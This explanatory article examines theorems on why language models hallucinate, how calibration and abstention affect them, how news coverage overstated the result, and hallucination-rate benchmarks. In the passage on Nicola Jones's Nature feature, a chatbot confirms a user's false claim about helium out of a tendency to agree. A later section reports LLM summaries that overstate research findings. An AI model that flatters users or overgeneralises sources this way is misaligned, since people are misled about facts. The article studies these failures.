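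To see how the terms interact, suppose that the only question is one person's birthday and that the training distribution always gives the right date. There are then 364 possible errors and two valid outputs, the right date and "I don't know".

| What the model does | Judge's error rate (err_iiv) | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses all 365 dates equally often | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
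| Always gives the same wrong date | 50.1% | 1 | below zero | 100% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | below zero | 0% |
| Always gives the right date | 0% | 0 | below zero | 0% |

The guesser gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the right one, which makes up half of the test. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is very close to the true error rate.

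Two of the other models have the largest possible δ, so the bound rules out nothing for either. One is always wrong and the other is never wrong. A large δ removes the guarantee of errors but doesn't make a model accurate.

### Why δ measures miscalibration

δ is a version of the weather forecaster's test, applied at a single level, 1/|E|, with the training text in place of the weather. Pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose that a model gives the statements above the threshold a total probability of 70%, while they make up 60% of the training distribution. Lowering those probabilities a little and raising the rest would make the model better at predicting text, which is what pretraining rewards. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the pretraining loss (the penalty for poor prediction) under this kind of rescaling. At a minimum of the loss the slope is zero, so a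 model flexible enough to make the adjustment should end up with a δ near zero.

The condition is weak, since the guesser in the table meets it perfectly while knowing nothing about the birthday. It is also only one of several things researchers call calibration. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four, including whether a model's outputs follow a specified distribution and whether its confidence reflects its correctness. Most people probably have the latter in mind, and δ doesn't measure it.

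The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* doesn't imply that models must state more falsehoods if they report their uncertainty accurately, though a reader could get that impression by taking "calibrated" in the title to refer to reported confidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that attached 0% confidence to every answer would have no calibration error in the confidence sense if every answer were wrong. If every answer were right, its calibration error would be the largest possible.

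The evidence that post-training changes calibration is also indirect. The preprint and the 2024 paper both reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less well calibrated afterwards. Kalai and Vempala note that these charts come from a multiple-choice test and don't measure the kind of calibration in their theorem. Anyone with access to the training text and the model's probabilities could estimate δ directly by comparing samples of real and generated text.

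### The birthday bound in numbers

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the preprint replaces err_iiv with something easier to count. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. In a million mentions of birthdays, for instance, 200,000 might concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, which gives an sr of 0.20. With N training examples, and with at least 99% probability,

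err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, or 364 for birthdays.

Training gives the model no information about the birthday of a person it hasn't seen, so the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* can treat that birthday as drawn at random after training. Whichever dates the judge accepts, it will be wrong about that person half the time on average. The theorem doubles the judge's error rate to get the lower bound on errors, and doubling one half gives one. The bound is therefore roughly the share of questions with unseen answers, which the singleton rate estimates.

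The remaining terms correct for the finite number of wrong dates and for chance in the training sample. With 364 wrong dates, 2/|E| is about 0.005. With a million training examples, the sampling term is about 0.118, so an sr of 0.20 gives a lower bound of about 0.08 − δ. With a hundred million examples, the sampling term falls to about 0.015 and the bound rises to about 0.18 − δ. With 100,000 examples, the sampling term is larger than sr, so the bound is negative even if δ is zero and doesn't constrain the error rate.

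Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model needn't do much worse than this. They describe an efficient learner that memorises every answer it sees and guesses uniformly about the rest, abstaining as often as the training text would. Its δ is zero. With a hundred million examples and the same sr, its error rate is at most about 0.20, so the lower bound can't be raised much for calibrated models in this setting.

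A figure such as 18% applies to questions about birthdays, not to everything a model writes, and it depends on the assumption that people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions that person. Users who ask mainly about celebrities would see fewer errors. For capitals of countries, which appear many times in the training data, sr is close to zero and the theorem gives no lower bound. Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely get these capitals wrong.

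A high err_iiv can come from a model that is too crude for its task, as well as from unseen facts. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. Such a model makes the same predictions after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", and the two prompts are equally common, its error rate is at least 50%. The bound for this case has no δ, so it applies even to miscalibrated models, but it requires exactly one valid answer to each prompt and so doesn't cover abstention.

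### How a model escapes the bound

Because the bound subtracts δ, a model that never errs must have a δ large enough to cancel the other terms, but this can be a modest amount. Suppose that a model recites every birthday it has seen and answers "I don't know" about everyone else, while the training text always gives a date. If sr is 0.20, about 20% of the training distribution consists of birthdays that the model hasn't seen. The model shifts that 20% of probability to "I don't know", so its δ is about 0.20. With a δ this large, the bound no longer requires any errors, and the model makes none.

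The database with a calculator, the counterexample in the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, escapes the bound in the same way. It is badly miscalibrated because it abstains on many questions whose answers appear in ordinary text. Even their phrase "inevitable only for base models" needs the word "calibrated", since a base model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would predict text badly. In a December 2025 talk on this work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

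Miscalibration helps a model avoid hallucination only if it stops the model from making things up. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, return to the 2024 setting and ask whether giving up calibration is enough to prevent hallucination. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to a statement outside its training data. In that setting, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If there are at most a thousand facts and a billion unseen statements, each unseen statement has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being true. A model that innovates is therefore almost certain to give some probability to a falsehood, whether or not it is calibrated, and nearly all the unseen statements to which it gives probability will probably be false. Calibration matters in the 2024 theorem because it forces a model to innovate whenever facts are missing from the training data.

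Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and had a human and four language models judge whether the output could be a review. The share of bad output closely followed the share of output that wasn't in the training data. But such models learn few rules. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true doesn't account for anything a system could work out from rules, such as the answer to a new addition problem. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

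Some kinds of miscalibration increase hallucination. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with differential privacy, which adds noise to training so that a model reveals little about any single record. In a small artificial world where all the facts were known, more noise steadily raised the hallucination rate. Giving extra weight to some training examples, which also disturbs calibration, lowered the rate modestly and unevenly.

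### From a bound to a scoring rule

The preprint was titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and the Nature version is titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Kalai and colleagues kept the main theorems but cut the database example and the paragraph about base models. In the Nature version, they describe hallucination as an unintended result of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in that description, but the proofs don't depend on how hallucination is described.

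The theorem's wording also changed, from "any base model" in the preprint to "any LLM" in the Nature version. Both are correct, because the inequality holds for every way of assigning probabilities to statements, including an assistant's. But with the new wording, only δ limits what the theorem implies about assistants. Kalai and colleagues add that aligned models (those whose post-training has worked as intended) should not hallucinate, and so should be poorly calibrated.

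Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist, even if post-training can remove them, because of the tests that developers use to compare models. Under accuracy scoring, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and abstaining has none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score that response below an answer with factual errors.

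Many exams for people discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Guessing is therefore worthwhile only above 50% confidence when the penalty is 1, above 75% when it is 3, and above 90% when it is 9.

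Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. The right penalty varies, since an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. When the penalty is stated, a single model can do well under all penalties by adjusting how often it abstains. If it is hidden, whether a cautious model outscores one that guesses more often depends on the penalty.

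### The experiment with four models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would favour a method that reduces hallucination, using four leading models and the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The method was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

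The table shows results without and with the check. The first two columns of figures come from questions with no rubric. The error rates were calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so they may be off by a point. The last two columns give average scores when the question stated the penalty.

| Model | Correct, no rubric | Wrong, no rubric | Score, stated penalty 0 | Score, stated penalty 1 |
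|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a rubric, the check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, the check raised every model's score at all four penalties that Kalai and colleagues tried (0, 1, 3 and 9).

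The gain at penalty 0 is weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from a different method than the one that lost under ordinary accuracy scoring. Abstaining has no benefit at penalty 0, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the original check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. At penalty 1, the original check also did better when the question didn't mention the penalty, so a large part of its advantage comes from penalising errors, whether or not the model is told about the penalty.

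Even without the check, stating the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's score at penalty 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models didn't adjust enough. At penalties 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

The experiment concerns which methods a test would reward. It doesn't show that developers would adopt open rubrics, or that training on them would reduce hallucination in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues also used default settings and didn't adjust for cost, so the figures are not a fair ranking of the four models.

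### Would anyone use a model that abstains?

A model that often answers "I don't know" may be accurate but of little use. *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* reports that Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation that users could quickly lose patience with a chatbot that admitted ignorance even 30% of the time. Xing also expected the necessary changes to raise costs.

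In the theorem's own setting, the user loses very little information when the model abstains. The model that recites the birthdays it has seen abstains on about 20% of questions. If it guessed at random on those instead, it would be right on one in 365 of them, which would add one correct answer for every 1,800 or so questions asked. The other guesses would all be false dates.

Real models often have partial knowledge, so they lose more correct answers by abstaining. In the SimpleQA experiment, GPT-5 with the consistency check gave about four fewer wrong answers for every correct answer it lost. For Gemini 3 Pro, the ratio was about two to one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the use. Someone trying to remember the name of a film may prefer a guess, while a pharmacist checking a dose probably won't.

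Kalai and colleagues reply that one model can serve both people if it responds to the stated stakes. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to make its best guess. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that training can strengthen this ability. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the trained models answered everything when the confidence threshold was zero. They made fewer errors as the threshold rose, and none when answering required certainty.

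Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify a threshold, so someone else usually has to choose it. Xing's objection applies to that choice, because a company that sets a high default may lose customers to one whose chatbot always answers. Hallucinations could therefore persist in products even though the theorem doesn't require them there.

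## How did a limit on base models become a headline about all AI?

Journalists and other writers dropped the theorem's conditions one after another, and the researchers' own wording made some of them easy to miss. The proof concerns calibrated base models and facts those models can't work out. Two weeks after the preprint appeared, Computerworld presented the result as a limit on AI in general. A year later, a news site told businesses that "a 2025 mathematical proof" ruled out eliminating hallucinations through further training, the remedy the theorem leaves open.

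### The preprint, the blog post and the article

Kalai and colleagues dated their preprint 4 September 2025, and OpenAI published their blog post about it the next day. The post ends with five claims that Kalai and colleagues consider misconceptions. One is "Hallucinations are inevitable". They answer, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." Another is that only larger models are intelligent enough to avoid hallucinating. They reply that a small model with no Māori can abstain when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

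On 18 September, Computerworld published an article by Gyana Swain under a headline saying that OpenAI "admits" hallucinations are mathematically inevitable. The table tracks four conditions across the three texts.

| Condition | Preprint | Blog post | Computerworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is a base model | In the theorem and a paragraph heading, but not in the title | Traces the errors to next-word prediction and adds that later training should ideally remove them | "AI" in the headline, "large language models" in the summary below it |
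| The model is calibrated | A subtracted term in the theorem, missing from the short formula in the introduction | Doesn't give the bound | Gives the short formula in words, with nothing subtracted |
| The model doesn't abstain | Describes a model that avoids all errors by abstaining | Gives abstention as the reason hallucinations aren't inevitable | Models "will always" produce hallucinations |
| The facts follow no pattern | Treats such facts separately from errors that a better model would avoid | "Arbitrary low-frequency facts", such as a pet's birthday | One of three factors that make hallucinations inevitable |

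The short formula in the preprint's introduction is

(generative error rate) ≳ 2 · (IIV misclassification rate),

where IIV stands for "is it valid". The wavy sign means "at least, approximately", and the approximation covers the subtracted terms. In Computerworld, this became "the generative error rate is at least twice the IIV misclassification rate". With nothing subtracted, a miscalibrated model can't escape the bound, and Swain goes on to write that AI systems "will always make a certain percentage of mistakes", however much the technology improves. But the bound depends on the training text, so it isn't a fixed percentage. Kalai and colleagues do mention 20% in their introduction, but only as a hypothetical share of birthdays that appear once.

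The same introduction made the restriction to base models easy to overlook. In it, Kalai and colleagues write that their analysis "applies broadly, including to reasoning and search-and-retrieval language models". This is true of the inequality, but a reader who stopped there could reasonably conclude that every such model must hallucinate. The heading that limits inevitability to base models comes several pages later.

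Swain's three factors are facts that rarely appear in training data, tasks beyond a model's capacity, and problems too hard for any computer, such as breaking a strong code. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues list all three as sources of error in base models. Their example of the third is a request to decrypt a message, and they count "I don't know" as a valid answer. Even a superintelligent system might be unable to break the code, but it could say so instead of inventing a message.

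The article's main example also fits its headline badly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Computerworld presents this as a demonstration of the findings, but the preprint uses it to illustrate a poor model. Kalai and colleagues add that DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably. Better engineering fixed this error, so it is a weak example of constraints that, in Swain's words, "cannot be solved through better engineering".

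Swain also quotes the preprint as stating that "ChatGPT also hallucinates" and that hallucinations remain a fundamental challenge for all large language models. Those words are in the blog post, which also contains the list of misconceptions. Computerworld left out the clause that follows them in the original sentence, "but we are working hard to further reduce them".

Finally, the Computerworld article places measured rates next to the theorem, reporting that OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini hallucinated 16%, 33% and 48% of the time when summarising public information. A reader could easily mistake these rates for the "certain percentage" that mathematics requires. None of these figures follows from the theorem, and the threefold difference between models from one company suggests that much of the rate depends on how developers build and train a model.

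### What the coverage got right

The summary below Computerworld's headline states that models can hallucinate "even with perfect data", which is true if "perfect" means free of errors but false if it means complete. If every birthday appeared many times in the training text, the singleton rate would be zero and the theorem would not imply any errors about birthdays. Kalai and colleagues note that a base model that matched its training distribution exactly would never err, although learning to do so would take a prohibitive amount of data.

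Some lines in the blog post could also suggest that errors are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues write that "Accuracy will never reach 100%", because there are real questions that no model could answer, whatever its size or its ability to search and reason. They imagine training an algorithm to predict pets' birthdays from photographs, a task that "would always produce errors, no matter how advanced the algorithm".

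Both statements are consistent with the reply about abstention. The pet algorithm has to name a date for every photograph, so it cannot abstain. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, so an abstention counts against it without being an error. Suppose 10 questions out of 100 are unanswerable. A model that gets the other 90 right and abstains on those 10 has an accuracy of 90% and an error rate of zero. In everyday speech, though, "less than 100% accurate" means "sometimes wrong", and readers of the blog post have to distinguish the two from one list item to the next.

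The article was also right that commercial chatbots still hallucinated and that common benchmarks encouraged it. Kalai and colleagues concede that training after the base model "is not fully successful" at removing errors. Readers who concluded only that they should check a chatbot's answers got good advice. But the coverage gave a mistaken reason for that advice, which matters more to people deciding whether the problem is worth working on.

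### How the claim spread

The claim soon circulated separately from the preprint. Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025), which quotes Computerworld, reports that OpenAI has said there is no way AI will ever stop hallucinating. The line below the headline adds the conclusion that AI will always need human guidance. FlowingData, a blog about statistics and charts, repeated the paragraph about the three factors.

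On 20 October, the claim appeared in a library's advice to students. In *Hallucinations Are Inherent to AI*, a post on the Illinois Institute of Technology library's website, McKissock (2025) attributes to OpenAI's article the view that hallucinations are "an inherent mathematical inevitability of the system". The sentence's footnote for OpenAI's article leads to the preprint, which contains a paragraph arguing the opposite, while its footnote for the claim leads to Computerworld. McKissock does note that hallucinations may become less frequent, a distinction the headline left out. The post's practical advice, to check facts and ask a librarian, doesn't depend on any theorem.

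One retelling kept a condition that Computerworld's headline dropped. The Swiss business school IMD published a piece that calls hallucination "a Gödelian inevitability", after Kurt Gödel, who proved that a consistent system of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The lower bound has nothing to do with Gödel's theorem. But the piece's next sentence makes an exception for a system that answers "I don't know", the same exception that Kalai and colleagues insist on.

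By September 2026, a small news site had published *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate* (Voss, 2026), which says that an unnamed "2025 mathematical proof" shows no prompt, guardrail or fine-tuning can bring the hallucination rate of current architectures to zero. If Voss means the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, the article is wrong both to limit the result to current architectures and to rule out fine-tuning. Their analysis doesn't depend on the architecture, and fine-tuning is a form of post-training, which can remove the calibration that the bound requires. Voss also concludes that the cost of checking a model's output is permanent. That may be true, but a company would need evidence about products and prices to know it.

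Live Science and ScienceAlert republished Wei Xing's essay for The Conversation, and Futurism reported on it. Xing writes that the preprint shows hallucinations are "mathematically inevitable" and not just a side effect of how developers currently train AI. The preprint's abstract attributes hallucinations to training and evaluation procedures that reward guessing, so the essay nearly reverses the preprint on this point.

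Xing also argues that users would abandon a chatbot that often admitted ignorance and that the remedy would cost too much. This argument is about markets and doesn't depend on the theorem. It also fits poorly with the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The title in Live Science's web address is "why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow", and Futurism's headline was *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*. Both presuppose that a fix exists. A company that declines to sell a cautious model because customers wouldn't like it is making a commercial decision, which it could reverse if customers changed their minds. Xing allows for this by describing the problem as possibly unfixable "at least as far as consumers are concerned".

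### Earlier headlines

The theorems gave mathematical backing to a claim people were already making, that nobody could fix hallucinations. In August 2023, three months before Kalai and Vempala released their theorem, Fortune carried an Associated Press story by Matt O'Brien (2023) whose headline ended "This isn't fixable".

Leffer (2024) reported on two of the theorems for Scientific American under the headline *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*. The line below the headline is milder and mentions ways to minimise the problem. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli overread their own diagonal proof when they told the magazine in a joint email that every language model is bound to hallucinate about some "part of the real world that it cannot learn". The proof establishes this only for a constructed ground truth, but a reader of the magazine would probably have taken "the real world" to mean ordinary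 facts.

The next paragraph of the Scientific American article gives two caveats missing from the headline. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, says the proof seems accurate but is too broad to explain why particular falsehoods occur. He adds that chatbots also hallucinate in response to simple requests, which the proof doesn't address.

The article also mentions Kalai and Vempala's result but changes the meaning of "calibrated". Scientific American describes calibration as a process by which developers adjust a model to favour some outputs over others. In the theorem, it is a property that pretraining tends to produce without such adjustment. The magazine edited the sentence on the day of publication because the first version confused calibration with reducing bias, but the edited version still describes calibration as a process.

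The headline of Nicola Jones's 2025 news feature in Nature begins *AI hallucinations can't be stopped* and ends by mentioning techniques that can limit the damage. In one of the feature's examples, a user claimed to know that helium is the lightest and most abundant element in the universe and asked a chatbot to confirm it. The chatbot did, though the right answer is hydrogen. Mirac Suzgun, a computer scientist at Stanford, attributes the error to models' tendency to agree with users. Many textbooks state that hydrogen is the lightest and most abundant element, so a lower bound based on facts that appear only once in the training data can't explain this error. No theorem shows that developers can't train away the tendency to agree.

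### Overreading in research papers

Some overreading happens before journalists are involved. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, Kalai and Vempala carefully limit their result on hallucination to pretrained models, to "certain types of facts" and to models that satisfy a calibration condition. They add that post-training may be needed to reduce such hallucinations. Researchers usually cite the theorem in one sentence, and the conditions are the easiest part to cut.

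*New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, cites the theorem to support the claim that AI tools have an error rate above zero however people use them. The theorem does not cover finished tools or every use. It also does not cover the commentary's opening example. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which summarises search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The falsehood was already in the source, whereas Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents contain none.

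Surveys also overread impossibility results. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* overreads undecidable propositions, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* overreads the diagonal proof. Overreading probably does more harm in surveys than in single papers, because newcomers rely on surveys instead of the original papers.

Suzuki and colleagues point out that academics, a Wikipedia article and Jones's feature in Nature had all overread the computability proofs as fundamental limits on language models. But even these specialists, who are writing against overreading, leave out a condition when they mention another result in passing, so it is not surprising that a reporter can do the same. They say Kalai and Vempala showed that hallucinations are inevitable when the real-world distribution differs from that of the training data. In fact, the theorem assumes that the training documents come from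 the same distribution as the text the model imitates, and only calibrated models have to make the errors.

### Why claims grow in the retelling

Researchers have studied how scientific claims change as people pass them on. The studies described here used health news, short abstracts and findings from psychology and medicine, not theorems about AI, so they can suggest explanations for the headlines about hallucination but can't confirm them.

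The best-known study, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), compared the strength of claims in 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with those in the original papers and 668 news stories. On its scale, for example, "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" is weaker than "drinking wine increases cancer risk". The researchers counted a press release or story as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper.

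| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the press release did | News stories that had it when the press release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results from animals, cells or simulations applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues conclude that most of the exaggeration was already in the press releases. The study is observational, so it doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggerated news. A striking topic might tempt both the press officer and the journalist to exaggerate. Exaggerated press releases also didn't clearly get more coverage. Among press releases about correlations, 57% of the exaggerated ones led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

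The Computerworld case belongs in the table's last column, with the less common cases, because OpenAI's blog post served as the press release and explicitly rejected the claim that became the headline. The email from Xu and colleagues to Scientific American is closer to the usual pattern, since they supplied the strong version of the claim themselves. Sumner and colleagues took each published paper as the baseline, so their method would miss the problem in surveys and commentaries.

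A follow-up, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that the share of press releases that overstated causation fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first study was widely publicized. The uncertainty ranges overlap (16% to 45% and 6% to 25%), and the fall in overstatement in news stories was not statistically significant. Exaggeration in the news remained strongly associated with exaggeration in press releases.

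Mathematics may also make a claim more persuasive. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 people who had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, and judged the quality of the research. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the abstracts, taken from an unrelated paper and containing an equation that made no sense in context. Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation more highly. Eriksson did not find the effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

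The word "mathematically" in a headline could have a similar effect on readers who can't check the proof, but Eriksson's experiment differs from this case in three ways. It measured how good people thought the research was, while the headlines misstated what the research had shown. The equations in the preprint are relevant and correct. And many readers of a technology magazine presumably have the kind of degree that seemed to protect Eriksson's participants from the effect.

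The grammar of scientific claims may be a more direct cause. Linguists call a sentence such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" a generic, because it describes a whole category without "some", "most" or "all". The title *Why Language Models Hallucinate* contains the generic "language models hallucinate". Its wording fits both the claim that some models sometimes hallucinate, which is plainly true, and the claim that all models often hallucinate, which goes beyond anything the theorem proves.

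Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how people interpret such sentences. They wrote 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals in three versions, one as a generic, one in the past tense and one with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". 192 people without a postgraduate degree and 240 with one rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Compared with generics, the past tense lowered the rating by 0.36 points and hedges by 0.30. People also found past-tense conclusions slightly more credible than generics, and hedged ones less credible.

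Expertise helped, but apparently only in the reader's own field. Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than lay readers did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. Scientists from other fields didn't differ significantly from lay readers, though there were too few of them to rule out a difference. Peters and colleagues warn that scientists may write generics assuming the public will interpret them as narrowly as they do.

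They also summarise earlier research, including experiments by their co-author Jasmine DeJesus. Analyses of published papers had found that many scientists use generics even for results from small and unrepresentative samples. In the experiments, undergraduates often judged a generic introduced by "demonstrates that" to be at least as conclusive and as general as the same generic on its own, while "suggests that" tended to weaken it. "Researchers prove that" presumably works like "demonstrates that". The verb is accurate for a theorem, since nobody doubts the proof, but it makes whatever claim follows sound equally certain, even if that claim leaves out the theorem's conditions.

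Language models now produce some of these retellings. Peters and colleagues gave the same conclusions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and both rated the generics as applying more widely than lay readers did, by 0.25 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3.1. When asked which wording would best report a typical finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% of the human participants. Most of the human participants (64%) preferred "this study suggests".

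In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models and checked whether each drew broader conclusions than its source. A summary could do so by turning a statement about a number of patients into a general claim, a past-tense result into a present-tense one, or a finding into a recommendation. For medical articles, they also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for a digest published by the New England Journal of Medicine. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which didn't differ significantly from the articles themselves in this respect.

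Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The share of summaries with one was 26 to 73 percentage points higher for ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek, depending on the model and the instructions, but never more than 20 points higher for the Claude models. Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing in March 2025, and developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages don't describe current ones.

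Instructing a model to be accurate often made its summaries worse. With a plain request, 46 of DeepSeek's 100 summaries contained a broad conclusion, but when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies, 87 did. ChatGPT-4o's count rose from 65 to 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24.

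## How often do language models err in practice, and do the theorems explain the rates?

In tests from autumn 2026, the share of wrong answers ran from about 2% to about a third, depending on the chatbot and the questions. The theorems explain little of that range. Most of it comes from what people ask, how developers train a model and how readily the model answers "I don't know". Some of the variation is only apparent, because publishers of "hallucination rates" divide the number of wrong answers by different totals.

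### Three rates from the same answers

A model's error rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated over all questions or only those the model answered. In the SimpleQA comparison of two OpenAI models by Kalai and colleagues, the older o4-mini got 24 of every 100 questions right and 75 wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong. Each abstained on the rest.

| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
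|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75/100 = 75% | 26/100 = 26% |
| Questions attempted | 75/99 = 76% | 26/48 = 54% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 75/76 = 99% | 26/78 = 33% |

A journalist could truthfully report that gpt-5-thinking-mini has a hallucination rate of 26%, 33% or 54%, depending on which questions are counted. The model gives a false answer to 26% of all questions, which is how often someone who asks a question will get one. It gets 54% of the questions it attempts wrong, which shows how far to trust the answers it gives. Of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, it answers 33% wrongly and leaves the rest unanswered.

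A scoreboard that counts only correct answers would put o4-mini slightly ahead. Per 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than the newer model, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong.

The last rate in the table can rise while a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40, for a rate of 20%. If its developer then teaches it the answers to those 40, it gets 90 right and still gets 10 wrong, and its rate rises to 100%.

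Artificial Analysis, a testing company, publishes this rate for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on the test, and explained that a high value indicates overconfidence, not ignorance. The model answered 54% of the questions correctly, so it was wrong on about 40% of them. Without The Decoder's explanation, a reader would probably conclude that 88% of its answers were false.

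### Factual recall in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, covers business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero, so Fable 5.2 must have been wrong on about 12% of the questions. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model didn't answer correctly, including abstentions. Fable 5.2's rate was therefore between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding.

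The lowest published rates were 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, and 8%, for a tiny model called LFM3-1.7B. These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, so LFM3-1.7B was wrong on at most about 8% of all questions, which is less than Fable 5.2. It presumably declined to answer most of them, and few people would prefer it as a source of facts.

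Models can also have the same share of wrong answers and very different hallucination rates. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Anthropic's earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got 12.1% of questions wrong on a multilingual factual test and answered "Unsure" to 55.2%. If the rest were correct, its hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis's definition would be 18%. Fable 5.2 also got 12% wrong, but its rate is about three times as high because it answered far more questions correctly. The two tests differ, so this comparison shows only how the definitions differ.

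Progress over the past year has been fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. An easier test can't explain the rise to 67, because the October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy, and most models scored lower on it. The hallucination rate of Google's models fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Removing easy questions should hardly affect this comparison, since the rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right.

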